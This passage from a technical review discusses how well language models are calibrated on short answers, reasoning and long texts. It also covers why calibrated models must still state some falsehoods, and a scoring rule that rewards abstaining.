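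This result seems to conflict with the finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that Qwen3 was badly overconfident on MMLU. But they had the model answer immediately, while Müller and colleagues read the answer letter after the model had reasoned through several options. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain why some reasoning models stayed calibrated, but they could not test this without access to the training details.

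### Why reasoning makes base models underconfident

The base models that were calibrated when they answered mathematics problems directly became underconfident when they reasoned before answering. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up much less than 100% of the samples.

Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 60% of its samples on every problem, and its mistakes are scattered over many different numbers. The most common answer is then right nearly every time, but its semantic confidence is only 0.60, so the model is underconfident by about 40 percentage points.

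Training does not easily correct this when the model reasons before answering. The model's most common answer is nearly always right, so it could lower its loss by favouring lines of reasoning that lead to that answer. But to do so, it would have to predict the answer before working it out. When the model answers directly, its first token already depends on which answer it is likely to give.

The theory predicts that calibration may fail here, but not whether models will be overconfident or underconfident. Aligned models that reasoned before answering were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on the harder problems of OpenMathInstruct-2. This may be because the samples more often agree on a wrong answer when the problems are hard.

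Müller and colleagues report more encouraging results for long answers, concluding that semantic calibration persists through many steps of reasoning. They drew ten samples for each prompt in seven sets of science and mathematics questions, with average answer lengths from 286 to 2,403 tokens. Agreement between the final answers was well calibrated, while stated confidence, P(True) and a method based on token probabilities were not.

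They left base models out of the test after finding that these models could not follow the long-answer tasks well enough, so this is not a replication of the base-model result. Their main summary measure is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which is weaker than calibration because it can be perfect even when the confidences are wrong. For example, if bins with confidences of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 have accuracies of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, the correlation is 1, but the model is underconfident by 40, 25 and 10 percentage points.

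For multiple-choice questions, they also had the model judge each option separately as correct or incorrect. With only two possible judgements, mistakes cannot scatter over many answers, so the kind of underconfidence seen on GSM8K is less likely to appear. The two studies therefore agree that repeated answers are informative after long reasoning, but they do not agree that the share of samples giving an answer can be read as a probability without correction.

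### Can a model predict its own answers?

The theory's main condition can be tested without knowing any correct answers. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers from a base model for each question in GSM8K and reduced each one to its final answer. They then used LoRA to train a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, to produce those final answers directly from the question. For chain-of-thought answers, the adapter had to predict the final answer the reasoning would reach without generating the reasoning.

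Unlike the training for P(IK), this teaches the adapter to predict what the model will answer, whether or not the answer is right.

They scored the adapter on 2,000 new questions by the KL divergence between the model's actual distribution of answers and the one the adapter predicted. They tested five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in all three answer styles, for a total of 15 cases. The original model tended to be well calibrated when the adapter predicted its answers well. The cases with poor prediction and poor calibration were those with chain-of-thought, plus the 0.5-billion-parameter model answering in sentences.

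Fifteen cases from one model family and one dataset are limited evidence. Most of the pattern comes from the difference between reasoning and answering directly, and other effects of reasoning could explain it. The smallest model is more informative because it answered directly, so we would expect it to be well calibrated if only reasoning harmed calibration. The adapter failed to predict this model's answers, which correctly indicated a calibration problem.

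### Why size seems to matter less here

Apart from that case, Nakkiran and colleagues found good calibration even in base models with a billion parameters or fewer. They used accuracy as a stand-in for scale, because developers often don't publish how much data and computation went into training. Among base models answering directly, accuracy and calibration error were not correlated. Kadavath and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, had found that larger base models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

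One likely reason is that the options are labelled with letters, which even GPT-3 often failed to match to the right options. Larger models may therefore do better partly because they have learned to use this format, which free-form answers do not require.

A weak model's confidence can also fall lower on free-form questions than on multiple-choice ones. If the model has not learned who won a prize, its 50 samples may name dozens of people, and the largest group of matching answers may have a share of 0.06. Such an answer is rarely right, so confidence and accuracy are both close to zero. On a question with four options, the top letter must have at least 25% of the probability assigned to the letters, and any preference for a particular letter raises this further. Low calibration error on hard free-form questions is thus partly a result of low confidence, and does not show that a small model's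 confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

The age of the models may matter too. Size had no consistent effect in the newer base models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested with letters. The larger Llama and Qwen models were only slightly better calibrated than the smaller ones, and the larger Gemma model was worse. These are only three pairs, but they suggest that the earlier trend may not continue once even small models can handle the format.

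### Calibration over long texts

Calibration on single tokens does not guarantee calibration over a whole text. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of old trigram models, which predict each word from the two words before it. These models are naturally calibrated on the next word, but they write mostly gibberish.

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, compared neural models' average loss on human text with the entropy of their predictions as they write their own text. The two should match if a model is calibrated in this sense. The paper reports both as perplexity, roughly the number of plausible next words. For GPT-2, perplexity was 23.7 on human text but 61.2 on the model's own long texts. For a smaller Transformer trained on news, the figures were 28.1 and 34.7.

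In training, the model always continues text written by people, but when it generates, it continues its own text, and an odd word makes later odd words more likely. To show how a tiny error per word can ruin a long text, the researchers describe a model that writes perfectly but has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each word of switching to random words for the rest of the text. Its average loss on human text is about 0.001 per word above the minimum, but 63% of its 1,000-word texts break down before the end.

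They also prove that raising the probability of every whole text to the same power and rescaling could both remove the mismatch and lower the loss. But this requires a sum over all possible texts, which no computer can carry out. As with chain-of-thought, the model would have to look far ahead to make an adjustment that lowers the loss. A version that looks only one word ahead reduced the perplexity of long texts from an older kind of network by almost 20.

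Larger models have not solved the problem. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) tested base models with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters on Wikipedia passages, stories and computer code. Entropy still rose as the models wrote, and on the passages and stories it rose about as much in larger models as in smaller ones. At the rate of improvement their theory predicts for stories, cutting the error to a tenth would take 10 billion times as much data. For code, it would take about a thousand times as much.

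Their explanation is that human text contains a long tail of rare words and ideas. However large a model's training data, some of these will appear in it only once, and the model may make errors after producing one. Code has fewer rare items, so adding data helps more with code. Instruction tuning reduces the entropy but raises the loss on human text, and the largest tuned models end up with too little entropy.

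This is consistent with the finding that base models are calibrated on short answers, since a phrase or a sentence ends before much error can build up. But even if a base model's short answers are calibrated, the claims in its long essays may not be.

### Calibrated models can still state falsehoods

A calibrated model can also be wrong very often. Kalai and Vempala argue that a calibrated base model must invent some arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch, even if its training text contains no errors. Such facts follow no rule that a model could learn.

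Their argument uses a method of estimating how much a sample has missed, which goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text give a birthday that appears only once. Then roughly 20% of birthday statements in new text of the same kind will give one that the training text never mentioned. A calibrated model must therefore put about 20% of its probability on birthdays it has not seen. It has no way to tell which are true, and each person has 364 wrong dates for one right date, so nearly all of these statements will be false. The result is a lower bound:

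rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small correction terms.

Calibration here means that statements a model generates with a given probability appear about as often in real text. It does not directly compare the model's confidence with whether its answers are correct. *Innovation* (2026) adds that the bound becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough, unless we assume that no unseen fact is much more probable than the others.

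Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to questions and to models that can reply "I don't know". They give a reason to expect the miscalibration term to be small. If a model put too much or too little total probability on the statements it rates above a threshold, scaling those statements' probabilities by one factor would lower its cross-entropy. This resembles the argument of Nakkiran and colleagues but covers a single threshold instead of every level of confidence. As evidence that base models are calibrated, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues cite the GPT-4 diagrams, but these concern multiple-choice letters, so they support this kind of calibration only indirectly.

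Some systems can avoid false statements despite the bound. A program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never errs, but it is not calibrated in this sense because it does not reproduce the distribution of real text. Alignment training can likewise reduce falsehoods while making a model less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to reduce them because most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", which makes guessing the best strategy.

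Semantic confidence can expose many of these guesses. If a base model has no information about someone's birthday, 50 sampled answers will be scattered over the calendar, and the most common date may appear only twice, giving a semantic confidence of 0.04. Almost all the sampled dates are false, but the low confidence is a clear warning that they are unreliable.

Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule that would reward models for acting on such warnings. The instructions state a threshold t, and a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a model with a calibrated confidence of 0.7 would lose 2 points on average by answering and should say "I don't know" instead.
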